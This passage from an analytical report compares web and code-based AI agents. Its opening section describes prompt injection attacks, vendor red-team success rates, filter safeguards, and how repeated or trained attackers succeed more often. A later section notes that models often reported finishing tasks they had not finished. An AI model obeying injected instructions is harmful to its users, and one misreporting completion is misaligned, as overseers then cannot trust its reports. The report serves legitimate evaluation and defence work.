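In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in content the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. In the order job, a customer could put such instructions in an order's delivery notes. OpenAI calls the problem an open challenge for browser agents, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI has admitted it may never be fully solved.

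Anthropic tests its models in browser environments that each contain an attack, with ten attempts per environment. The first two rows below come from its July 2026 test and the others from a revised test in September. All the models used extended thinking.

| Model | Environments | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments with at least one success | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
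| Claude Opus 4.8 | 129 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 110 | 2.09% | 7 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 110 | 6.04% | 18 | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 110 | 2.64% | 10 | 0% |

Auto mode uses one filter to inspect what the agent reads and another to block dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. Without auto mode, better models are not always safer. Claude Sonnet 5 had a lower rate than any model in the table, at 0.93% in July and 0.28% in September.

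The zeros are good results, but the true rate could be higher. With no successful attacks in 110 environments, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 2.7% of new environments of the same kind. The September attacks were also developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and an attacker who practised on the current one might do better.

Attackers succeed much more often when they can try repeatedly. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The sample was probably small, because these percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of screen use had 14 scenarios.

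The quality of the attacker matters at least as much, so an attack rate means little without a description of the attacker. In September, an automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 in coding environments. A stronger version, trained for longer, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards the stronger version as a stress test because it had practised on those scenarios, which real attackers usually can't do.

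The security company Gray Swan compares different developers' models using a benchmark of attacks collected in public competitions. In the September version, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against the strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The rates for most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published these figures, but Gray Swan ran the tests.

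OpenAI reports a similar contrast between direct attacks, which arrive in the user's own messages, and indirect ones, which arrive in outside content. Web agents mostly face indirect attacks. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol is 99.99% robust against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern for the previous generation. In *FrontierBreach*, a test that uses long business tasks, the security vendor PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

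A successful attack should count as a failure of the agent and its harness together, since either could have stopped it. It should count even when the agent finishes the task, for example if the agent cancels the right 40 orders but then emails the customer list to a stranger.

### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is for the agent to ask the user before any consequential action. In an automated test nobody answers, so the run ends unfinished and an agent that asks scores worse than one that acts without asking. Testers can fix this by adding a simulated user that approves correct requests and rejects wrong ones.

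Filters that block actions can also block legitimate ones by mistake. If a filter wrongly blocked 0.5% of legitimate cancellations, and any block ended the run, an otherwise perfect agent would finish the 40 cancellations 82% of the time (0.995⁴⁰). If the filter instead checked all 40 orders as one list, with the same error rate, the agent would finish 99.5% of the time.

Anthropic's browser results give only the success rate of attacks, which would be 0% even for an agent that refused to do anything. To judge a defence, a buyer also needs the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks with the same safeguards on.

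Fable 5.1 hands some requests to an older model when a safety filter flags them as related to cybersecurity or biology. Without injection safeguards, 29 browser attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, 21 of them in attempts where a request had been handed to the older model.

### Where code-based agents meet the same obstacles

A coding sandbox usually has no CAPTCHAs, advertisements or other customers, but a code-based agent can encounter them when it uses the internet. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) tested a system that calls websites' internal APIs directly. Of 94 sites, 61 had no significant bot detection, 24 limited the rate of requests and 9 used a protective firewall. The system was typically 6.8 times as fast as a browser on unprotected sites but only 2.1 times as fast on heavily protected ones, because its requests had to pass the same checks as a browser's. The sample may favour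 permissive sites, and the paper did not test any that block all traffic from outside a browser.

Rate limits can cause failures that go unnoticed. If an agent had to cancel 40 orders through a shop's API that accepted only ten requests a minute, a script that ignored error replies might cancel ten orders, have the other 30 requests refused, and exit normally. The agent would be at fault if the documentation mentioned the limit, but the test is at fault if its sandbox blocks a download that the task requires.

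Code-based agents also install packages written by strangers. A malicious package can run with the agent's permissions, and its documentation can contain injected instructions. It isn't clear whether agents face more injection risk from screens or from code. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in screen tasks and 0.3% in coding tasks. Anthropic's tests with an automated attacker had the opposite result, with 0.07% of attempts succeeding in screen tasks and 9.26% in coding tasks. The scenarios differed, and the older model answered 95% of the coding requests.

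### Scoring blocked runs

*Emergence WebVoyager* points out that testers have no standard way to score tasks affected by CAPTCHAs, rate limits or outages. The scoring method they choose can change which agent ranks higher.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 62 | 68 |
| Failed through its own error | 18 | 26 |
| Blocked by the site | 15 | 4 |
| Stopped to ask for approval, with no reply | 5 | 2 |
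| **Score with every run counted** | **62.0%** | **68.0%** |
| **Score without blocked runs** | **72.9%** (62 of 85) | **70.8%** (68 of 96) |
| **Score without blocked or unanswered runs** | **77.5%** (62 of 80) | **72.3%** (68 of 94) |

Agent B scores higher if every run counts, but Agent A scores higher if blocked runs are excluded. As with runs that a model's provider interrupts, counting every run suits a customer, while excluding blocked runs suits a researcher who wants to measure skill. But excluding them measures A's skill accurately only if A would have done as well on the blocked tasks as on the others. If no website had blocked A, its score could have been from 62% to 77%, even with the unanswered requests counted as failures.

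That assumption is often doubtful because sites tend to guard logins and forms more closely than public pages, so leaving out blocked runs may remove many of the harder tasks. To compare two agents' skill, a tester should use only the tasks on which neither was blocked, and report how many tasks remain.

Evaluators should set the rule for excluding runs before the test starts. Pham-Dinh and colleagues removed nine blocked sites from Online-Mind2Web and warned that the resulting scores aren't comparable with scores on the full set. Excluding even one site can change a score. Operator's 68.6% on *Emergence WebVoyager* would rise to about 71% without Booking.com. That site accounts for 35 of the 535 tasks, and Operator succeeded there only 35% of the time.

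When a site blocks an agent near the end of a run, evaluators should also check whether the agent had already made an error that would have failed the task. For example, if it had chosen the wrong hotel before the CAPTCHA appeared, the run should count as the agent's failure.

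## Why agents have done better with code

Web agents have trailed coding agents even on hosted copies of websites, where nobody blocks them, so obstacles on live sites can't be the whole reason. Six other explanations are common. They are compatible, and several probably contributed, but they lead to different predictions, and experiments from 2026 test most of them.

### More training on code than on screens

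Developers can train a model on huge amounts of public code and text. Recordings of people using software, with every click labelled, are much scarcer. A new model has therefore been trained on far more examples of programming than of navigating menus. If this caused the gap in reliability, training on a modest number of recorded sessions should bring large gains, mostly in the software that the recordings cover.

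*OS-Helix* trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 31,000 samples from successful desktop runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, plus 40,000 general samples. The model's success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 46.5% to 62.8%. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 samples, it reached 57.6% with demonstrations that used only the screen and 60.6% with demonstrations that mixed screen and code, so screen practice alone produced most of the improvement.

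Code isn't automatically easier for a model, though. When the researchers gave a code tool to Qwen3-VL-32B without further training, its success rate fell from about 34% to about 32%. The same tool made no difference to Qwen3.5-27B and raised a related model's success rate by 3.6 points. These changes are small, but they suggest that an agent does best with the interface its developers trained it to use.

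Developers can now create the missing practice tasks. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) had coding agents install 200 applications, fill them with realistic data and take screenshots as evidence that the setup worked, which a second agent checked. Models then wrote tasks for each application, and 12,103 remained after filtering. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 successful runs by a larger model. Its pass rate rose from 1.6% to 4.4%, just above the 3.9% of a model twice its size. Its average score rose by roughly 3.5 points with each doubling of the training data.

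A 4.4% pass rate is still very low, and the skill transferred poorly to other applications. After training on a quarter of the applications, the small model's average score rose from 16.7 to 24.2 on those applications but only from 12.3 to 14.1 on the others. Larger models may transfer better. In *OS-Helix*, removing every training sample from the nine application domains that OSWorld covers, nearly half of the desktop data, lowered success by only 0.4 points.

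Lack of practice with screens was probably a major cause of the gap in 2024. By late 2026 it explains few of leading models' failures in common desktop software, but it may still matter for small models and for specialized applications that few training sets include.

### Exact feedback from errors and tests

A failed command or test usually shows what went wrong, while a web page can look the same whether or not a click worked. Coding agents should therefore find it easier to fix their mistakes. Code should also suit reinforcement learning better, because that training depends on reliably rewarding successful attempts.

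Feedback during a run can raise a model's score substantially. *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on BenchCAD, where a model has to write a program that reproduces a solid object from four drawings. The score reflects how much the model's shape overlaps with the original. GPT-5.5 scored 43.8% when it had to answer at once and 79.0% when it could run its program, look at and measure the result, and revise it. OpenAI reported a smaller gain from the same kind of access, from 44.4% to 55.8%, so the harness affects how well a model uses feedback.

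Screen-based agents may also benefit from checking their work. On the *Gym-Anything* tasks, Gemini 3 Flash inspected its own work in 91% of successful runs and 70% of failed ones, while loops of repeated, ineffective actions were twice as common in the failed runs. These are only correlations, but *Gym-Anything* also tested checking more directly. Whenever the agent declared a task finished, a second model reviewed the screenshots and told it what was missing. Completion on 200 very long tasks rose from 11.5% to 14.0%, a gain of only five tasks that could be due to chance.

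Rewards for screen tasks are harder to build. The same researchers compared three kinds of verifier with human judgments of 60 runs. Model-written scripts that checked the final state agreed with people only 43.3% of the time, mostly because they couldn't read the applications' file formats. A model that simply judged the whole run agreed 81.7% of the time. The best method agreed 93.3% of the time. It gave a model a checklist and the right answers, which software had extracted from each task's setup scripts. For example, for a task that asks for an operator's total flight time in October, the verifier is given the answer of 135 minutes.

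Reinforcement learning also works on screens when the rewards are of reasonable quality, but *OS-Helix* describes a complication. The researchers first used GSPO, a standard training method that compares how likely the new and old versions of the model are to produce each token, then averages over all tokens in a sample. A script contains many more tokens than a click. In a sample with nine 20-token clicks and one 420-token script, the script makes up 70% of that average, although it is only one of the ten actions.

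During training, the share of actions that used code rose from 27.9% to 40.0%, and the success rate fell from 62.8% to 60.5%. The researchers then averaged within each action first and gave all actions equal weight:

w = exp[(1/K) Σₖ δ̄ₖ]

Here K is the number of actions, and δ̄ₖ is the average log-ratio of new to old probabilities over the tokens of action k. With this change, code stayed at 26.1% of actions and the success rate rose to 66.4%. So using more code did not always help, even for an agent that could use it well.

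The feedback explanation still holds in late 2026, but it explains less than it may seem to. An agent can't learn from an error message that it misunderstood the user. In *CUAWright*'s failure analysis, GPT-5.5's most common problem on OSWorld 2.0 was misreading the task, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was producing results that looked right but were not precise enough. Adding separate agents to plan and verify the work didn't help either model, partly because the planner often wrote inaccurate success criteria.

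### One script in place of many clicks

If every step carries some risk of an uncorrected error, then by the earlier pⁿ calculation, a script that replaces 100 clicks should fail less often than the clicks would. So an agent that controls websites with code should succeed more often than one that clicks through the same sites, and its lead should grow as tasks get longer.

Microsoft's Webwright is a good test of this idea, because it changes how the agent acts without requiring the site to have an API. Lu, Xu and colleagues, in *Webwright*, describe a harness of about 1,000 lines of code that gives the model only a terminal. It works as follows:

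1. The harness sends the model the task and the history so far. The model returns its reasoning and a shell command.
2. The command can write or run a script that uses Playwright, a library for controlling a browser from a program. One script can fill in a whole form or work through a list.
3. The harness runs the command in a local folder and returns the printed output, logs, errors and any screenshots.
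4. The agent corrects its script and tries again, in a fresh browser if it wants one. The code and logs persist, so it can discard the browser session.
5. Every 20 steps, the harness replaces the history with a summary.
6. Before finishing, the agent sets up a check of its own work and runs a final script in a fresh folder, which produces new logs and screenshots. It then judges whether the task succeeded. If the verdict is failure, the harness discards the agent's claim to be done and the loop continues.

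The researchers added this last check because models often reported success without finishing. It can't catch every error, since the same model that misunderstood a task also judges the result. It also suits searches better than transactions, because rerunning a whole exploratory script that has already placed an order could place a second one.

With GPT-5.4 and a limit of 100 steps, Webwright scored 86.7% on Online-Mind2Web, the test on 136 live websites. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84.7% in the same harness. The best result on this test in the 2025 *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* was 42.3%, from GPT-5 in a harness that acted one step at a time.

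Most of that rise had little to do with scripts. An agent that ran GPT-5.4 and clicked by screen position scored 83.4% in the *Fara-1.5* tests, only 3.3 points below Webwright. On the hardest tasks, where scripts should help most, both scored 76.6%. The judging may also favour Webwright. The benchmark's automatic judge has marked many failed runs as successes in other tests, and here it saw only the screenshots the agent had been told to save, so the agent influenced the evidence used to judge it.

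CUAWright, a later harness that shares a lead author with Webwright, extends the approach to desktop software. Every action, including moving the mouse, is a terminal command, and the agent sees a screenshot only when it asks for one. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, with a main agent that works in code and a separate agent that handles the screen when necessary. The table compares both harnesses with more conventional ones running the same models.

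| Test and model | Conventional harness | Code-first harness | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 88.1% (CUAWright) | not compared |
| Odysseys, GPT-5.4 | 33.5% | 77.5% (CUAWright) | not compared |
| OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 | 13.9% | 25.7% (CUAWright) | $16.10 → $10.10 |
| OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 27.6% (CUAWright) | $13.90 → $4.40 |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 26.9% (StateAct) | $72 → $7.80 |

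The OSWorld 2.0 figures count only tasks completed in full. CUAWright's runs left out three of the 108 tasks because its researchers couldn't run them reliably. Even with the conventional harnesses, GPT-5.5 already did most of its work on that test through code, APIs and files rather than clicking.

The strongest support for the idea that scripts help by saving steps comes from Odysseys, a set of 200 long browsing tasks with instructions averaging 272 words. CUAWright led the clicking agent by 15.6 points on easy tasks, 19.6 on medium ones and 66.0 on hard ones, where the clicking agent scored only 3.7%. By contrast, a lead of 4.7 points on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web would arise by chance about one time in ten. Webwright reached 60.1% on Odysseys with the same model, so about 17 points of CUAWright's lead there came from differences between two harnesses that both work in code.

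Other results suggest that the number of steps only partly explains why agents have done better with code. Webwright averaged 76.1 steps per task on Odysseys, compared with 81.3 for the clicking agent that led the leaderboard in April 2026. The two agents ran different models, but Webwright's scripts did more per step without making the runs much shorter. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) tested whether sending several clicks in one response makes a screen-based agent more successful. Restricting GPT-6 Astra to one action per response left its score on a set of OSWorld tasks at 91.6% but raised its average time from 127 to 183 seconds.

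Direct access to data seems to matter at least as much. *CUAWright* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 fell from 27.6% to 15.5% when the model was told not to change files through commands, though it could still write scripts that moved the mouse.

But an agent can't do everything in code. Without its screen agent, StateAct earned 45.9% partial credit on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 54.8% for the conventional harness and 61.6% for the complete system. The complete system used the screen agent in 28 of the 108 tasks. If the 15.7-point loss came entirely from those tasks, their scores fell by an average of about 61 points. CUAWright's agent used mouse or keyboard commands in 75 of 105 tasks. It completed 33% of the tasks it did entirely in the terminal and 25% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The agent also chose when to use mouse or keyboard commands,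 so the two groups may not have been equally hard.

Capable models tend to choose scripts when they can. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, asked agents to look for bugs in 102 web applications. When Claude Opus 4.7 could either write Playwright scripts or use ready-made actions such as "click", it overwhelmingly wrote scripts. It also preferred Playwright scripts to scripts that controlled the mouse and keyboard. GLM-5V-Turbo, a weaker model, mostly used the ready-made actions. Opus did better with Playwright, finding 42.6% of the known bugs, compared with 32.9% when it had to use the mouse and keyboard. The comparison of preferences covers only two models, though, and OS-Helix's drift towards code during training shows that preferring code can also be a mistake.

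In late 2026, then, scripts still give agents a real advantage on long web tasks. On short ones they mostly save time.

### Weak perception of screens

Unlike an agent that runs commands, a screen-based agent has to recognize controls, read their state and click in the right place. If poor vision caused the gap between web and code tasks, better training in these skills should have closed much of it, and crowded interfaces should be harder for agents than simple ones.

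Aggarwal and Welleck describe how the training changed. Two years ago, agents needed numbered marks drawn over a screenshot, or a separate model, to find their targets. Developers then generated training examples automatically. The software that draws an interface has the position of each button, so a program can pair a screenshot with the right coordinates without human labelling. Models now write click positions as ordinary text. Developers next built large sets of practice environments, then worked on speed. This history fits the rise in scores for locating controls, but it isn't an experiment, and models improved in other ways over the same period.

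*Gym-Anything* has more direct evidence about crowded interfaces. Gemini 3 Flash passed 25.3% of tasks in visually simple software and 21.6% in the most complex, a fairly small drop. Qwen3-VL-2B fell from 3.2% to zero. After training, it did better at every level of complexity, but its pass rate still fell from 7.6% in simple software to 1.3% in the most complex. Visual complexity therefore seems to be a serious problem mainly for small models.

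By September 2026, leading models no longer needed code to do well on short desktop tasks. The agents in *cua-speedrun* received only screenshots and acted by mouse and keyboard. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored 91.6% on 50 tasks chosen to represent OSWorld. These scores include partial credit, and the agents may have done some of the work in code, since they could use the keyboard to open a terminal on the desktop.

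Better vision can't supply information that isn't on the screen. Yang and colleagues point out that a file or web application can look the same on screen in different states. The software company Reflex ran into a similar problem when it asked Claude Sonnet to accept all of a customer's pending reviews on an administration site. According to Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*, the screen-based agent accepted one of the four reviews and moved on, because the others were further down the page. The API version of the same agent received all four as data. A more careful agent would have scrolled, so this is partly a failure of reasoning. Poor perception was a strong explanation for the gap in 2024 but is a weak one for leading models now.

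### Stable and reversible sandboxes

Coding agents usually work in a stable container that a tester can reset. If this were the main reason for their success, web agents should do nearly as well on stable copies of websites.

Changes to live websites don't explain the gap between web and code tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* hosts its 31 websites itself, yet every agent in the table above completed fewer than 30% of its tasks, while scores on the live websites of Online-Mind2Web were over 80%. Task length is a likelier reason for this difference than site stability, because agents averaged more than 250 steps per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with fewer than 30 on the original OSWorld. Live data can't explain the old gap on the original OSWorld either. In 2024 the best agent failed 88% of its tasks, but Epoch AI found that only about 10% of the tasks depended on the internet.

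Stability matters more for training. Reinforcement learning requires many attempts from the same starting point, which the owner of a live shop is unlikely to allow. *OS-Helix* used more than 100 resettable desktops at once, and *Gym-Anything* ran over 400. Coding had such environments earlier, which probably gave it a lead that computer use has since narrowed.

In real work nobody can reset the system, so code-based agents lose this advantage too. *CUAWright* warns that changing files or application data directly can have irreversible effects, and it leaves safeguards such as automatic rollback to future work. A script that bypasses the shop's confirmation page may be more likely to finish the order job, but also more likely to do serious damage.

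### Coding tests that are easy to score

Benchmark designers like tasks that a program can check, and software development has plenty of them. Coding scores may therefore come from the part of programming that is easiest to check automatically. If so, agents should do much worse at software work that has no ready-made tests.

The bug-finding study by Hong and colleagues suggests that they do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly rejected 98.7% of the faulty applications but found only 37.7% of their known bugs. Opus 4.7, the best of 17 models, found 42.6%. When Opus read the source code without opening the application, it found 35.9% of the known bugs, and only 10.6% of the faults it reported matched a known one. The list of known bugs is probably incomplete, so some of the unmatched reports may have been right. METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI code changes that pass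 automatic tests suggests the same.

Tests of computer use are selective too. *Gym-Anything* kept only about 3,400 of 16,600 candidate applications, because the rest needed things like a paid licence, an online account or special hardware. Selecting what is convenient to test has probably raised scores for both code and computer use, and there is no good estimate of which gained more.

Selection can't explain why code helps when the tasks stay the same, as they did on Odysseys. But selection still affects most comparisons between a coding score and a web score, including those published in late 2026.

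### Equal success at different cost

Aggarwal and Welleck, by contrast, expect sufficiently capable agents to succeed equally often through a screen or an API, with efficiency the only difference. Their four-task comparison fits this view, as do most of Bechard and colleagues' results on business platforms.

The results on OSWorld 2.0 also fit the idea that stronger models need less help from the interface. A code-first harness raised GPT-5.5's completion rate by almost 12 points. It barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate, though it cut that model's cost by two-thirds. However, this compares only two models, and neither of the original harnesses relied purely on clicking.

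Odysseys is the main evidence against this view, with a 44-point gap for the same model. GPT-5.4 may not count as sufficiently capable, but the claim is weak if any remaining gap can be attributed to a model that isn't good enough yet. A fairer test would be whether the gap on long tasks shrinks as models improve. CUAWright with GPT-5.5 scored 88.0% on Odysseys, so a result for GPT-5.5 or a later model using only clicks would be a useful comparison.

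There is much less doubt that code is cheaper when a suitable interface exists. Reflex measured the difference on its administration site, where the agent also had to find the right customer and mark an order as delivered. These are the averages for Claude Sonnet:

| | Screen | API |
|---|---|---|
| Steps or calls | 53 | 8 |
| Time | about 17 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Input tokens | 551,000 | 12,000 |

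The "45x" in Reflex's title is the ratio of input tokens. It comes from three runs by screen and five by API on a single task. Reflex sells software that generates such APIs, and the screen-based agent succeeded only after the company gave it a 14-step walkthrough. The direction of the result is believable, but the ratio shouldn't be applied to other jobs. The difference in cost on the business platforms was much smaller.

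Even StateAct's ninefold saving depends on the baseline. *StateAct* compares its cost of $7.80 per task with about $72 for Claude Opus 4.8 in the conventional harness. *CUAWright* lists $31.40 for the same model and score, which would make the saving fourfold.

In Reflex's own data, the screen-based agent took anywhere from 43 to 68 steps on the same task. This contradicts Reflex's argument that better models won't reduce the number of steps, because the interface determines it. In *cua-speedrun*, raising Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium reasoning effort cut its average from 56.0 to 32.5 steps. The agent produced more than twice as many tokens but finished in 268 seconds instead of 492, and its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. At low effort, it kept repeating actions that didn't work.

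A faster computer doesn't always make an agent faster. When the same researchers cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from a few seconds to a few hundredths of a second, GPT-6 Astra's average time per task rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. Screenshots now arrived before the application had finished responding. In one run, the agent opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and 5.8 seconds later requested another.

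Clicking has also become cheap on short tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged $0.11 per OSWorld task and scored 91.6%, the same as GPT-6 Astra's best configuration. Longer tasks cost far more. On a selection of tasks from OSWorld 2.0, Astra earned 75.0% partial credit at $7.39 and about 15 minutes per task.

A script can also be reused. Webwright's average cost with GPT-5.4 was $2.37 per Online-Mind2Web task, and each run could leave behind a reusable program. A shop that cancels old orders every Monday might then need no model for later runs. However, the script would need its own checks, because a site redesign could break it without causing an error. *Webwright* predicts that future agents will use tested scripts for common steps and go back to clicking when a page is new, unstable or inaccessible to code.
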